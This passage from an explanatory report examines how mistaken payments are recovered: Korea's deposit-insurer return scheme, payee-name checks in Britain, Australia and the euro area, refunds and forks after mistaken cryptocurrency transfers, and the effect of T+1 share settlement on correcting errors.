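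The KDIC buys the payer's legal claim and gets the recipient's contact details from banks, telephone companies and the government. It asks the recipient to repay and seeks a court order if the recipient doesn't respond. It deducts its costs from the money it recovers and pays the rest to the payer, according to KOVAN, a Korean payments company.

The KDIC had returned 3,862 payments out of 12,669 applications by the end of August 2022, according to Lee's *Deposit Insurance Corporation Returns 4.8 Billion Won of Mistaken Transfers*. The table also includes earlier figures from Song's *1.6 Billion KRW Mistakenly Transferred by 1,299 People Recovered*, Lee's *Over 2,000 Remittances Returned Due to Errors Since Mid-Last Year*, and Lee's *Forecast*. All the totals start from July 2021.

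| Up to the end of | Applications | Returned | Share by number | Share by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 5,281 (7.7 billion won) | 1,299 (1.6 billion won) | 25% | 21% |
| February 2022 | 7,064 (10.4 billion won) | About 2,000 (2.5 billion won) | 28% | 24% |
| May 2022 | 9,836 (14.5 billion won) | 2,964 (3.7 billion won) | 30% | 26% |
| August 2022 | 12,669 (18.4 billion won) | 3,862 (4.8 billion won) | 30% | 26% |

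The share by value is lower because larger payments came back less often. The average application was for about 1.45 million won, and the average returned payment was about 1.24 million won.

A customer's overall chance of recovering a mistaken payment is probably higher than 30%, because the KDIC takes only cases in which the bank has already failed to recover the money. For example, if banks recover 50 of 100 mistaken payments and the other 50 customers all apply to the KDIC, a 30% recovery rate there would return 15 more, for a total of 65.

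The KDIC's own success rate is also higher than 30% if the applications it could not accept are excluded. Song reports that the share of applications qualifying for help rose from 17.2% to 47.6% by the end of 2021, so most applications in those first months did not qualify. Others were still in progress when the agency counted them.

Most recipients who returned money through the scheme did so voluntarily, according to Lee, although their banks had already asked them once. Some may not have received or believed the first request. Asia Economy's *'Error Remittance Return Support' Limit Raised for Three Months* describes an employee who made a mistake while paying a supplier and faced repaying the money personally. The bank said the recipient was unreachable, and a lawyer said the case would take four to six months. The KDIC found the recipient through telephone companies and learned that the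 recipient had taken the bank's messages for a phone scam.

If such misunderstandings are common, the euro area's rule denies refunds to many payers whose recipients would have agreed. But under the British and Australian rules, a recipient with a good reason to keep the money may lose it by ignoring a genuine message.

Statements from other countries are less precise. *Confirmation of Payee* (2019), by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, said that banks did not recover "a significant number" of accidentally misdirected payments. ASIC found in 2011 that the industry had hardly any data on how often customers made such mistakes or how well banks corrected them. ASIC planned to have banks spend three months counting the payments they did and did not recover.

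### How a name check works

Banks have traditionally sent payments by account number alone. A customer who typed "Jane Brown" with John Green's account number paid John Green. Australia's Code requires banks that don't compare names and numbers to warn customers about this.

A payee-name check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account before the payment is made. In Britain and Australia the service is called Confirmation of Payee. According to Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee: The journey so far* (2025), when a customer in Britain pays someone for the first time, the customer's bank looks up the recipient's bank in a directory and sends it the details directly, with no central database of names. The recipient's bank compares the details with its records and sends back a result.

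Finextra's *What Australia’s Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* describes what Australian customers see:

- **Match:** The bank displays the name on the account.
- **Close match:** The bank also displays the name, so a customer who typed "Jon Smith" can confirm that "John Smith" is the right person.
- **No match:** The bank shows a warning. If the account belongs to an individual, it doesn't reveal the name, to protect that person's privacy.

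The customer can go ahead with the payment after any of these results. Sometimes the check gives no result, for example because the recipient's bank doesn't take part. This used to be more common in Britain. The six largest banking groups had to introduce the check by June 2020, but in October 2022 it covered only 92% of payments through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. The Payment Systems Regulator then ordered about 400 more banks and payment firms to join by October 2024 (*Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage*, 2022). Coverage is now above 99%.

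Dutch banks introduced a name check before Britain did. Australia considered one in 2011, as part of a package that one bank thought would cost it about A$500,000. Industry bodies called the cost excessive for the number of mistakes, and ASIC chose warnings and a better recovery process instead. Australian banks launched a name check in July 2025. A year later, more than 100 institutions offered it, according to *Confirmation of Payee passes 150 million checks in year* (Lagonsin, 2026).

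### Who pays if the customer ignores the warning?

A customer who makes a payment despite a warning usually bears the loss. Nationwide tells customers it is not liable if they pay the wrong account. Under an earlier voluntary code in Britain, banks could refuse to reimburse a customer who had ignored a failed name check, according to Wright Hassall's *Update on the improvement of protection for consumers*.

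Since October 2025, European Union law has required banks in the euro area to offer a name check for ordinary and instant transfers. If a bank does not carry out the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the customer. It is not liable if it warned the customer and the customer went ahead anyway.

So it matters that customers pay attention to warnings. When ASIC considered adding more of them in 2011, critics argued that customers would "switch off" and click through. ASIC thought that well-designed and well-placed warnings did make people more careful. A name check warns customers only when something doesn't match, so it is harder to ignore than a general reminder that appears before every payment.

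### Do name checks reduce mistakes?

Pay.UK, which runs the British name check, measures the check's effect by the share of Faster Payments that lead customers to make a recovery claim. Its *Shaping payments in Australia* (2025) reports that the share for "incorrect account" claims has fallen by 59% since the check began in 2020. An article Pay.UK published a month earlier gave a fall of 53%, apparently for recovery claims in general.

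The number of mistakes may have fallen by much less than 59%, because customers now make more payments. If there were 100 claims per million payments before the check, a 59% fall would leave 41 per million. If customers now made two million payments, there would be 82 claims, only 18% fewer than before. Pay.UK gives the percentage but not the number of claims. Faster Payments grew 24% by value between 2020 and 2021 alone.

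The kind of payments people make may also have changed. Customers don't have to retype the account number when they pay a saved payee, so if such payments become more common, the share of payments sent to the wrong account will fall even without a name check.

A stronger test would compare banks that introduced the check early with banks that introduced it late. The Payment Systems Regulator made this kind of comparison for scams. It looked at money that customers of the six largest banking groups sent to scammers' accounts, and compared accounts at banks with the check to accounts at banks without it. It examined only the types of scam that a name check might prevent:

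| Period | Estimated effect on value | Estimated effect on number |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Third quarter of 2020 to fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| Third quarter of 2020 to first quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Third quarter of 2020 to second quarter of 2022 | None discernible | None discernible |

The check's effect on scams may have faded because scammers changed their methods. Some banks told the regulator that scammers were learning to persuade customers to go ahead despite the check. Banks were also introducing other fraud controls, which made its effect hard to isolate. People who mistype account details aren't trying to get around the check, so its effect on honest mistakes should last longer.

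The regulator also concluded that misdirected payments had fallen as banks introduced the check, citing its own analysis and anecdotal evidence from banks. It estimated that adding the 400 remaining firms would cut losses from misdirected payments by about £2 million a year. It warned that the estimate might be too high, because some recipients return the money promptly anyway.

The expansion was expected to cost about £20 million a year, so preventing mistakes would not have justified it alone. The regulator relied mainly on the expected reduction in scams, which it put at £6.5 million to £19 million a year and considered an underestimate. But the £2 million estimate for preventing mistakes covers only the firms that had not yet joined, which handled a small part of all payments, so the check may save much more at the large banks.

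One Australian bank reported that its customers had abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result, according to *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) by Australian Payments Plus, which runs the service. This number doesn't show how often customers heed the warning, because that depends on how many warnings the bank issued. If it issued 500,000, customers heeded about 90% of them, but if it issued 5 million, they heeded only about 9%.

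An abandoned payment also does not always mean a mistake was avoided. Some customers may have typed the right account number but given a shop's trading name when the account was in the shop owner's name. Others may have corrected a typing error and paid a minute later, which is what the check is for.

Despite these gaps, name checks probably prevent many mistakes. If a customer mistypes an account number and enters someone else's, that person will rarely have the same name as the intended payee, so a check that reaches nearly every account will detect most such errors. How many payments it prevents depends on how often customers heed the warning, which the published totals do not measure. Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) counts more than 150 million checks in the first year, but this is a measure of use, not of errors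 prevented.

### Mistakes that a name check misses

When NAB, one of Australia's largest banks, introduced the name check, one of its executives said it was "not a silver bullet". The check can only show whether a name matches an account, so it misses the many mistaken payments that go to an account with the name the customer expected.

Suppose a customer owes a plumber named Sam Reed 450 euros or 450 Australian dollars. The table shows four ways to get the payment wrong and how the recovery rules treat each one.

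| Mistake | Result of a name check | Euro-area rules | Australia's Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistypes the account number and reaches Ana Costa | No match | Recipient must agree | Applies |
| Picks the customer's landlord, Tom Hall, from a list of payees | Match, or no check for a saved payee | Recipient must agree | Applies |
| Sends Sam Reed 4,500 instead of 450 | Match | Recipient must agree | Does not apply |
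| Pays Sam Reed 450 twice | Match | Bank can recall the duplicate within 10 business days | Does not apply |

Australia's Code covers only money that reached an unintended recipient, so it excludes the wrong amount and the duplicate payment. The name check also misses both errors because Sam Reed is the right person to pay. The 75,000 duplicate payments that Santander UK made in 2021 would also have passed a name check, as long as the original payments went to the right people.

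Banks need other checks for these errors, such as a warning when a customer is about to send the same amount to the same person twice in a day, or ten times the usual amount. The extra money is also easier to recover than money sent to a stranger, because Sam Reed is easy to contact, has a business reputation to protect and can deduct it from the next bill.

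## Can a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer be recovered?

Nobody can recall a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain, so someone who sends bitcoin to the wrong address recovers it only if someone else can return or replace it and agrees to. The sender usually has no institution to ask for help, whereas a customer who pays the wrong bank account can ask two banks.

Mistaken cryptocurrency transfers can be recovered more often than the technology would suggest, because someone is sometimes able to return or replace the money. Miners have refunded accidental fees worth millions of dollars, and the issuer of the largest dollar token can destroy stranded tokens and issue new ones. But bitcoin or ether sent to an address that nobody controls is almost always lost.

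### Why a confirmed transfer has no recall

A blockchain is a record of transactions, and thousands of computers keep identical copies of it. To send coins, the owner signs an instruction with a private key, a secret number that controls the address holding the coins. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address has enough coins, but they cannot check whether the owner meant to make the transfer.

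An unconfirmed transaction first waits in the mempool, a store that many computers on the network keep in memory, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Waiting for confirmation*. While it waits, the sender can often replace it with another transaction that pays a higher fee. In 2023, a bitcoin transaction with a mistaken fee of about $500,000 spent only 6 minutes and 35 seconds in the mempool, according to No BS Bitcoin's *F2Pool to Return 20 BTC Tx Fee to Owner*.

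A bitcoin transaction is confirmed when a miner includes it in a block. Miners compete to add each block by doing an enormous number of calculations, and every block builds on the one before. To remove a transaction, someone would have to redo its block and all later ones faster than the other miners add new ones. In the 2008 paper introducing bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 10% of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of replacing a transaction one block deep, but only a 0.02% chance once it is six blocks deep, which takes about an hour.

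Since 2022, blocks on Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, have come from validators, who deposit ether, the network's currency, as security. A block normally becomes final after about 15 minutes. To reverse it after that, validators would have to forfeit at least a third of all deposited ether.

Replacing the blocks that contain the transfer would not be enough to recover the coins, because anyone could resubmit the original signed transaction. The sender would also have to get a conflicting transaction into the new blocks. No company has the authority to reverse the transfer either. Bithumb could delete its false bitcoin because they existed only in its own database.

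### Where the coins can end up

The sender's chances depend on who controls the place where the coins arrive.

| Mistake | Who might be able to return or replace the coins |
|---|---|
| Sent to a stranger's address | The stranger |
| Sent to an address whose key nobody has | Only the issuer, if the coin is a token that has one |
| Sent to a contract with no withdrawal function | The token's issuer, or the network's users by changing its rules |
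| Sent on the wrong network | Whoever can control the same address on that network |
| Sent with an excessive fee | The miner or validator that collected the fee |

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It can hold coins, but it releases them only as its code allows. If its programmers never wrote a function for returning a particular token, any of that token sent to the contract stays there.

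Bitcoin addresses contain check digits, so wallet software rejects nearly all mistyped ones. People are more likely to paste a valid but wrong address. One person sent $1.36 million of the dollar token USDT to the contract that runs USDT, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Someone accidentally burns $1.36 million Tether*. The sender had first made a small test transfer to the same address, which showed that the coins would arrive but not that anyone could spend them afterwards.

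### Deposits on the wrong network

Many blockchains use the same address format as Ethereum, and an ordinary private key controls the same address on all of them. If Alice sends Ben tokens on the wrong one of these networks, he can usually find them by switching his wallet to that network.

Recovery is harder if the address belongs to an exchange, because the exchange holds the key and its staff have to retrieve the deposit. Kraken's *Crypto assets deposit recovery* lists a fee of $200 for an unsupported token on a supported network and $500 for an unlisted asset on an unsupported network. Kraken warns that some deposits cannot be recovered.

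Exchanges nevertheless handle many such cases. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Binance, the largest exchange, resolved 381,616 cases of uncredited deposits worth $4.4 billion in 2022 and 2023, an average of about $11,500 per case. The causes included wrong addresses, incompatible tokens and blockchain upgrades, so not all the cases were customers' mistakes.

For 2025, Binance reported 38,648 recoveries of incorrect deposits, worth $48 million, an average of about $1,200 each. It also gave a cumulative total of just over $1.09 billion, which cannot be right if it recovered $4.4 billion in two earlier years. The company may have changed what it counts. Neither set of figures includes failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

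### Relying on the recipient

The largest mistaken transfer to be returned was less risky than it looked. On 21 October 2022, the exchange Crypto.com sent 320,000 ether, worth $416 million, to another exchange, Gate.io, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crypto.com CEO admits company accidentally sent 320,000 ETH*. Crypto.com had meant to move the ether to cold storage, a wallet kept offline.

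Crypto.com's chief executive, Kris Marszalek, told Reynolds (2022) that the ether sent by mistake had gone to the company's own corporate account at Gate.io (*Crypto.com CEO says its exposure to FTX was limited to $10 million*). Crypto.com's system allowed transfers of that size only to approved addresses. Gate.io returned the ether after raising the account's daily limit, and Marszalek said the money had never been at risk.

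A list of approved addresses keeps coins from going to strangers, but it does not protect a customer of an exchange that fails. FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, went bankrupt three weeks after the transfer. Crypto.com also had an account there, and Marszalek said it had recovered $990 million from FTX. If the 320,000 ether had gone to FTX in November, Crypto.com could have had to wait with other creditors, as KfW did at Lehman.

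Compound's case is a better test of strangers' goodwill. Compound is a lending program on Ethereum, and holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to it. In 2021 they approved an upgrade with a bug that let some users claim far too many COMP as rewards. Morris (2021) reported in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* that the founder, Robert Leshner, asked recipients to keep 10% as a reward and return the rest, and threatened to report those who refused to the tax authorities.

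Many users objected to the threat, and Leshner quickly softened his tone. The Tally Newsletter, which covers voting on such projects, counted about 480,000 COMP at risk:

| What happened to the tokens | COMP |
|---|---|
| Returned by recipients | 163,000 |
| Still unclaimed shortly before the fix | 126,000 |
| Lost | About 190,000, worth around $60 million |

Recipients returned about 46% of what they had taken. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* valued the returned tokens at over $51 million. That is a lot for people who could have stayed anonymous, but nobody can tell how much they returned out of conscience and how much because of the reward or the threat.

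Any change to Compound's program took seven days of review, voting and delay, and Compound could not stop users from claiming tokens in the meantime. The delay exists to let people withdraw before a malicious change takes effect. Some COMP holders voted against an emergency halt because it would have interrupted other services that claimed rewards automatically.

### Refunds of accidental fees

Every transaction includes a fee for whoever adds it to the blockchain. A sender who sets the fee far too high can often find out who received it, because most miners work in pools and it is usually possible to tell which pool produced a block. Pools are companies that combine many miners' computing power.

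On 27 September 2021 a user of the trading platform DeversiFi deposited $100,000 and paid a fee of 7,676 ether, about $23 million. DeversiFi traced the error to its software passing a decimal to a program that could handle only whole numbers. The program silently changed the decimal into a different number instead of rejecting it, so a value of about 34 billion became about 36 quadrillion, a million times larger. The user had to approve the fee on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores private keys, but these devices sometimes showed very large fees in hexadecimal, a notation that uses letters as well as digits.

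Other users had hit the same bug but lost nothing, because their transactions failed when they did not have enough ether to pay such a fee.

DeversiFi noticed the fee about 80 minutes after the deposit. The miner regularly sent newly mined ether to Binance, which agreed to pass on DeversiFi's contact details. The miner replied by e-mail that evening and began returning the ether within an hour. The miner returned 7,626 ether, or 99.3% of the fee, and DeversiFi let the miner keep the other 50.

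In 2023, Paxos, which later created 300 trillion dollar tokens by mistake, accidentally paid a fee of 19.8 bitcoin, about $500,000, on a single transfer. The transfer was worth $2,000 according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miner F2Pool Returns 19.8 BTC to Paxos After Overpaid Fee* (2023), but only $200 according to The Block (2023). F2Pool, the mining pool that received the fee, said it would share the money among its miners if nobody claimed it within three days. Paxos claimed it, and F2Pool checked the company's identity and refunded the whole fee five days after the payment.

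Other pools have made different choices:

- In 2019 the pool Sparkpool split a fee of 2,100 ether, worth about $300,000, with the sender, according to CoinDesk's *Mining Pool Splits $300K Ether Fee With Accidental Sender* (2019).
- In 2020 someone paid about $5 million in fees on two transactions. Sparkpool and another pool, Ethermine, gave the money to their miners, according to The Block's *Ethermine and SparkPool will distribute mysterious $5 million transaction fees to miners*.
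- In December 2024 Foundry, the largest bitcoin pool, refunded 8.18 bitcoin, or about $777,000, as reported in TheEnergyMag's *Foundry Refunds 8.18 BTC in ‘Inadvertent’ Bitcoin Transaction Fees* (2024).
- In November 2025 a user paid almost one bitcoin, about $105,000, to send $10, according to TheEnergyMag's *MARA Pool Mines Bitcoin Block With 1 BTC Fee* (2025). It is unclear whether the pool, MARA, returned it.

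Refunds are fairly common, perhaps because a mining pool has a reputation to protect and never expected the money. The sender still has to notice the error and come forward before the pool pays its miners. After that, the pool would have to refund the fee from its own funds or ask thousands of miners to return it.

### A rescue that an attacker completed first

Coins at an address that nobody controls can sometimes be recovered by gaining control of the address. In 2022 the trading firm Wintermute tried this with 20 million tokens of Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum.

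The Optimism Foundation was lending Wintermute the tokens to trade on exchanges. Wintermute gave the foundation the address of its multisig, a wallet that needs several people's signatures. But a multisig is a contract, and Wintermute had created it only on Ethereum, so there was no contract at that address on Optimism. The foundation had sent two test transfers, and Wintermute had confirmed both.

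On Ethereum-type networks, the address of a new contract can depend on who creates it and how many contracts that creator has already made. Wintermute could therefore create a wallet at the address holding the tokens by repeating the right steps on Optimism. It believed nobody else could do this and scheduled the attempt for 7 June, eight days after it told the foundation about the mistake.

An attacker took control of the address first. According to Wintermute, the attacker copied the original set-up from Ethereum, then created wallets in batches of 162 until one appeared at that address. The attacker soon sold one million tokens.

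Wintermute accepted full responsibility and promised to buy back whatever the attacker sold. It also gave the attacker a week to return the rest, offering possible consulting work and threatening to reveal the attacker's identity. On 10 June the foundation announced that the attacker had returned 17 million tokens and kept two million as a reward (Locke, 2022). Wintermute had to replace three million of the 20 million tokens, which would cost about $2.4 million based on the roughly $16 million reported for the whole amount.

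A technical rescue has to happen before someone else takes the stranded coins, because the blockchain shows everyone where they are. Wintermute could attempt its recovery only once, so waiting for expert help made sense while it thought nobody else could reach the tokens. That assumption was wrong, and it contributed more to Wintermute's loss than the wrong address did.

### Tokens that their issuer can replace

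A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one dollar, usually because a company holds reserves to back it. The company may have special powers over the contract that records who owns the tokens. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze tokens at an address, destroy them and issue new ones, according to The Block's *How Tether uses its USDT 'recovery mechanism' to restore lost user funds* (2020).

In September 2020 someone sent $1 million of USDT to a contract of the trading project Swerve, which had no way to send it out again. Tether asked a Swerve representative whether the tokens were stuck and whether freezing the contract's address would disrupt the project. Tether also requires senders to prove they own the sending address. Within days, Tether's technology chief confirmed that the user had received the money back, according to ForkLog's *Tether returned $1 million to user* (2020).

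Tether had recovered $87 million of misdirected USDT by early 2022, according to The Block's *Tether has recovered $87 million in USDT sent to wrong addresses*. It charged $1,000 or up to 10% of the sum, whichever was greater, so someone who had lost $5,000 would pay a fifth of it. Tether does not guarantee recovery, and in 2020 its recovery mechanism worked on only two of the eight blockchains that carried USDT.

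The method suits tokens stuck in a smart contract, because destroying them takes nothing from anyone. If the tokens have reached a stranger, Tether would have to decide whether that person has a right to them. The stranger may say, for example, that the sender owed them the money.

Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, wants to avoid such decisions. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing users' money at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary", according to Fortune (2026). Customers of the trading platform Drift had blamed Circle for not freezing USDC while hackers were moving it. The GENIUS Act, a US law, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when legally obliged to, but does not require them to act on their own initiative during a theft, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026).

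An issuer that acts quickly will sometimes freeze the wrong address. By the end of 2025, Tether had released 3.6% of the addresses it froze that year, half of them within about 18 days, according to BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026). The share frozen by mistake could be higher or lower, because Tether may release an address for other reasons and some owners of wrongly frozen addresses may still be waiting.

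### What a court can order

A court can order a known recipient to return coins, as it can with a bank payment, but someone must be able to carry out the order. Crypto.com's mistaken A$10.5 million refund was in a bank account, which a bank could freeze. If the coins are in a stranger's own wallet, only that person can move them.

Recovery can fail even after the company that issues a token freezes it, as a theft case in Wisconsin shows. A fraud victim lost about 381,000 USDC in 2025, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Circle, which issues USDC, froze the tokens under a court order. In December a judge ordered Circle to cancel them and issue the same amount to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it could not, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against it.

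One tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code. Circle has also reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors under which it could permanently freeze some tokens and issue replacements to victims, which would have nearly the same effect as the order Circle said it could not follow.

In another theft case, a program's developers retrieved stolen money under a court order. After the 2022 theft from Wormhole, a service for moving coins between blockchains, the thief put some of the money into Oasis, a wallet service, which used its own multisig to retrieve it in 2023. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, inferred that Oasis had not contested the order. Someone who sent a payment by mistake could in principle seek a similar order, but most losses would not justify the expense.

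### Changing the chain: The DAO and Parity

If nobody has the power to return coins, the network's users can make it possible to return them by changing the rules that their software enforces. This is called a hard fork. Users who reject the change can keep the old rules, and the network may then split in two.

Ethereum's users did this in 2016 for The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the blockchain and held about 14% of all ether. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks. On 20 July, most users adopted software that moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, into a new contract from which investors could claim refunds. The change did not reverse other people's transactions from those weeks.

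Supporters of the fork argued that this was plainly theft, that time was short and that the repair would hurt nobody except the thief. They also worried about one attacker owning more than 4% of all ether. Opponents replied that the fork would break Ethereum's promise that nobody could interfere with its programs, and that The DAO's terms gave its code precedence over any description of it. They also argued that if users could reverse one transaction by agreement, governments and companies would ask for more reversals. Some opponents kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

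In November 2017 another accident froze about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million, in 587 wallets made by the company Parity. The wallets relied on code in one shared contract to move their money. A user took control of that contract, which Parity had left unprotected, and triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. The owners could still see their ether but could not move it.

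In April 2018 a Parity employee proposed a fork that would restore a working version of the shared contract. The case was in some ways stronger than The DAO's, because nobody disputed who owned the ether and the repair would have taken nothing from anyone. But people who had lost ether to other bugs had received no such help, and critics did not want to rescue a company that also wrote some of Ethereum's most widely used software. They also feared another split. In a vote weighted by each voter's ether holdings, 55% opposed the change and 39% supported it. Parity said it did not intend to split the network, and the ether stayed frozen.

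The amount of support for a rescue seems to have mattered more than its merits. The DAO's investors owned about one seventh of all ether, so a large part of the network stood to gain from a rescue, while Parity's customers owned about half of one percent. Ethereum was also barely a year old in 2016, and by 2018 far more businesses depended on it having a single transaction history.

The Optimism Foundation faced the same choice in 2022. A network upgrade could have stopped the attacker from moving Wintermute's tokens, but the foundation decided against one because it was not the tokens' custodian and did not want to set a precedent.

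### A trade that executed as signed

On 12 March 2026, someone used the website of Aave, a lending program, to exchange $50.4 million of dollar-pegged tokens for Aave's own token, AAVE, and received about $36,000 worth. The contracts worked correctly, because the user had signed an order to accept at least 324.94 AAVE and received 327.24, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*.

Part of the route went through a trading pool that contained only about $73,000 of ether and AAVE. Pools of this type usually keep the product of the two quantities constant. If a pool holds *x* dollars' worth of ether and *y* dollars' worth of AAVE, someone who adds *a* dollars of ether receives AAVE that had been worth

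*b* = *y* × *a* / (*x* + *a*).

With $36,500 on each side of the pool, a buyer adding $50.4 million would receive about $36,470 of AAVE, ignoring fees, which is nearly all the AAVE in the pool. Adding $500 million would have yielded only slightly more.

The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) compares the two projects' explanations. Aave stressed that its website had warned of a 99.9% price impact and that the user had ticked a box accepting a possible total loss. CoW Swap, which arranged the trade, also found faults in its own system. An outdated limit had caused it to reject quotes worth $5 million to $6 million, and a competing trader with a better route twice won the right to carry out the order but never did. Even the rejected quotes would have lost the user about 90%.

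Others collected most of the money the user lost. The trade left the pool full of ether and almost without AAVE, so anyone who sold AAVE to it next got an extremely high price. Titan Builder, a firm that assembles Ethereum blocks, reportedly gained about $34 million, and a trading program about $9.9 million. Aave offered to return its fee of $110,368, or 0.2% of the loss. As of mid-March the user had not contacted either project, so nobody else knows what they meant to do.

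Price bands would have stopped this trade on a US stock exchange during regular hours. Aave has since added a similar protection that blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings, which is harder than dismissing a box on the order screen.

### How many coins have people lost?

The best-known estimates cover lost bitcoin in general, not just mistaken transfers. In 2017 Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, estimated that owners could no longer spend between 2.8 million and 3.8 million bitcoin, about a fifth of those then in existence. It grouped coins by age and activity, then estimated the losses in each group. In 2020 it counted as lost the 3.7 million bitcoin that had not moved for at least five years.

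Most of those losses probably come from forgotten keys and discarded computers. The method also counts coins as lost when their owners are only holding them for a long time. In July 2025, for example, someone moved about 80,000 bitcoin that had been untouched for 14 years.

Conor Grogan, of the exchange Coinbase, used a narrower method for ether, counting only coins that are provably stuck, such as those in broken contracts or at addresses that nobody can control. In July 2025 the total was 913,111 ether, or about 0.8% of the supply, and Parity's frozen wallets were the largest item. The total is a minimum because it leaves out lost keys.

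Neither method can detect a transfer to the wrong person, because it looks the same as an intended payment on the blockchain. The recipient may also spend the coins the same day.

### Reversible tokens and delayed withdrawals

In 2022, Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed tokens that a sender could get back within a short dispute period, after which the transfer would be final. The sender would first ask a panel of judges to freeze the tokens. If the judges agreed, both sides could present evidence, and the judges would return the tokens or release them to the recipient. If the recipient had already passed some on, the contract would trace them and freeze the right share at each later address.

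This proposal is intended mainly for theft, where there may be visible evidence such as an exploited flaw. Mistakes are harder to judge because the blockchain doesn't record what the sender intended. A dishonest buyer who had already received the goods could claim to have meant to send 100 tokens instead of 1,000. Sellers would therefore have a reason to wait until the dispute period ended before shipping.

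Users would also have to trust the judges, and blockchains were meant to make such trust unnecessary. The judges could take bribes or make mistakes, and a government could order them to freeze a critic's money. Supporters can answer that people would choose whether to use such tokens, and that holders of USDT already trust one company that promises them no hearing. Circle's president told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the company was considering some form of reversibility but also wanted payments to be final.

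The owner of a wallet that delays withdrawals can cancel a mistaken one without a judge, because the coins have not yet reached anyone else. In 2016, Malte Möser, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer described such a wallet for bitcoin and called it a vault. The owner announces a withdrawal and can cancel it with a separate key during a set waiting period. The vault would need a change to bitcoin's rules, but a contract on Ethereum can already work this way.

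With a 24-hour delay, someone who pasted the wrong address would have a day to notice. The delay would not help a sender who learns of the mistake a week later, when the intended recipient complains, and it would make the wallet useless for buying a coffee. It also would not recover an excessive fee, because the miner collects the fee as soon as the first transaction is confirmed. DeversiFi addressed that risk by setting a maximum fee in its software.

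## Do faster settlement and instant payments leave less time to correct errors?

Share trades and most bank payments used to involve a wait whether people wanted one or not, unlike withdrawals from a bitcoin vault, where the owner chooses the delay. US share trades now settle only one business day after the trade, and an instant payment reaches the recipient within seconds.

Faster settlement has not shortened the time for cancelling a mistaken trade, because exchanges' deadlines do not depend on the settlement date. It has cut the time for correcting a trade's details, but US firms adapted without a clear rise in failed settlements. Instant payments make a bigger difference, because a payer who notices a mistake after 20 minutes can no longer stop the payment and has to ask for the money back.

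### Two deadlines after a mistaken trade

The first deadline, for asking the exchange to cancel a trade, is counted from the time of the trade. US stock exchanges allow 30 minutes, as they did when trades took two days to settle. BNP Paribas had until 11 a.m. on the next trading day to cancel its sale to Armin S., regardless of when the sale was due to settle.

The second deadline is settlement. Until then, a firm that can't cancel a trade can still correct the account or payment details, or borrow or buy shares it doesn't have.

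Suppose a broker mistakenly sells 10,000 shares on Monday. If it buys them back the same day, the clearing house nets the two trades and the broker has nothing to deliver. If it buys them back on Tuesday, the purchase settles one business day after the sale, so the broker must borrow the shares for a day or deliver late. The gap is one day under both T+1 and T+2, but under T+1 the broker has to find the shares by Tuesday instead of Wednesday.

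A clearing house may also need time to deal with an error. In the J-Com case, Japan's clearing house announced its cash settlement two business days after the trades, one day before they were due to settle. Under T+1, it would have had to decide by the day after the error.

### From T+2 to T+1

The United States moved to T+1 settlement on 28 May 2024, according to the *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) by SIFMA and ICI, two trade associations, and DTCC, the company that clears US share trades. Canada, Mexico and Argentina had moved the day before. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) requires T+1 for most trades on EU exchanges from 11 October 2027. Britain and Switzerland plan to switch at the same time, according to the FCA's *About T+1 settlement*. *UK and Europe enter final year before T+1 settlement transition* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the EU, Britain and Switzerland were all still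 on schedule in October 2026.

The change matters most to investment managers, who often buy shares for several funds in one trade. The manager tells the broker how to divide the shares among the funds, a step called allocation. The broker sends back a confirmation of the details, and the manager or its custodian bank affirms that they are correct. If someone has recorded the wrong fund, price or number of shares, the two sides usually find out at this stage.

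US firms should now finish these steps by 9 p.m. Eastern Time on the day of the trade, five hours after the market closes. Before the change, DTCC's *T+1 Affirmation Report* warned that firms would lose a full day for sorting out problems, leaving only those five hours. For Europe, The Investment Association (2024), a British trade body, cites an estimate that T+1 cuts the time for processing trades by about 83%. That is equivalent to going from 12 working hours to two.

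European firms have to allocate and confirm trades faster even before the switch to T+1 settlement. New EU deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, according to Societe Generale's *Regulatory T+1 Takes Effect in Europe in December 2026* (2026). A survey cited by Jakubowski (2026), in *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition*, found that 68% of firms still did some of their trade matching manually.

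### Settlement failures barely changed

A trade fails to settle when one side does not deliver the shares or the money on the due date. If T+1 had left firms too little time to correct their records or find shares, more trades should have failed.

| Period | Failure rate at NSCC, the clearing house | Failure rate for other trades at DTC, the depository |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, under T+2 | 2.01% | 3.24% |
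| 29 May 2024, first day of T+1 settlement | 1.90% | 2.92% |
| July 2024 | 2.12% | 3.31% |
| April 2026 | 2.14% | 3.01% |

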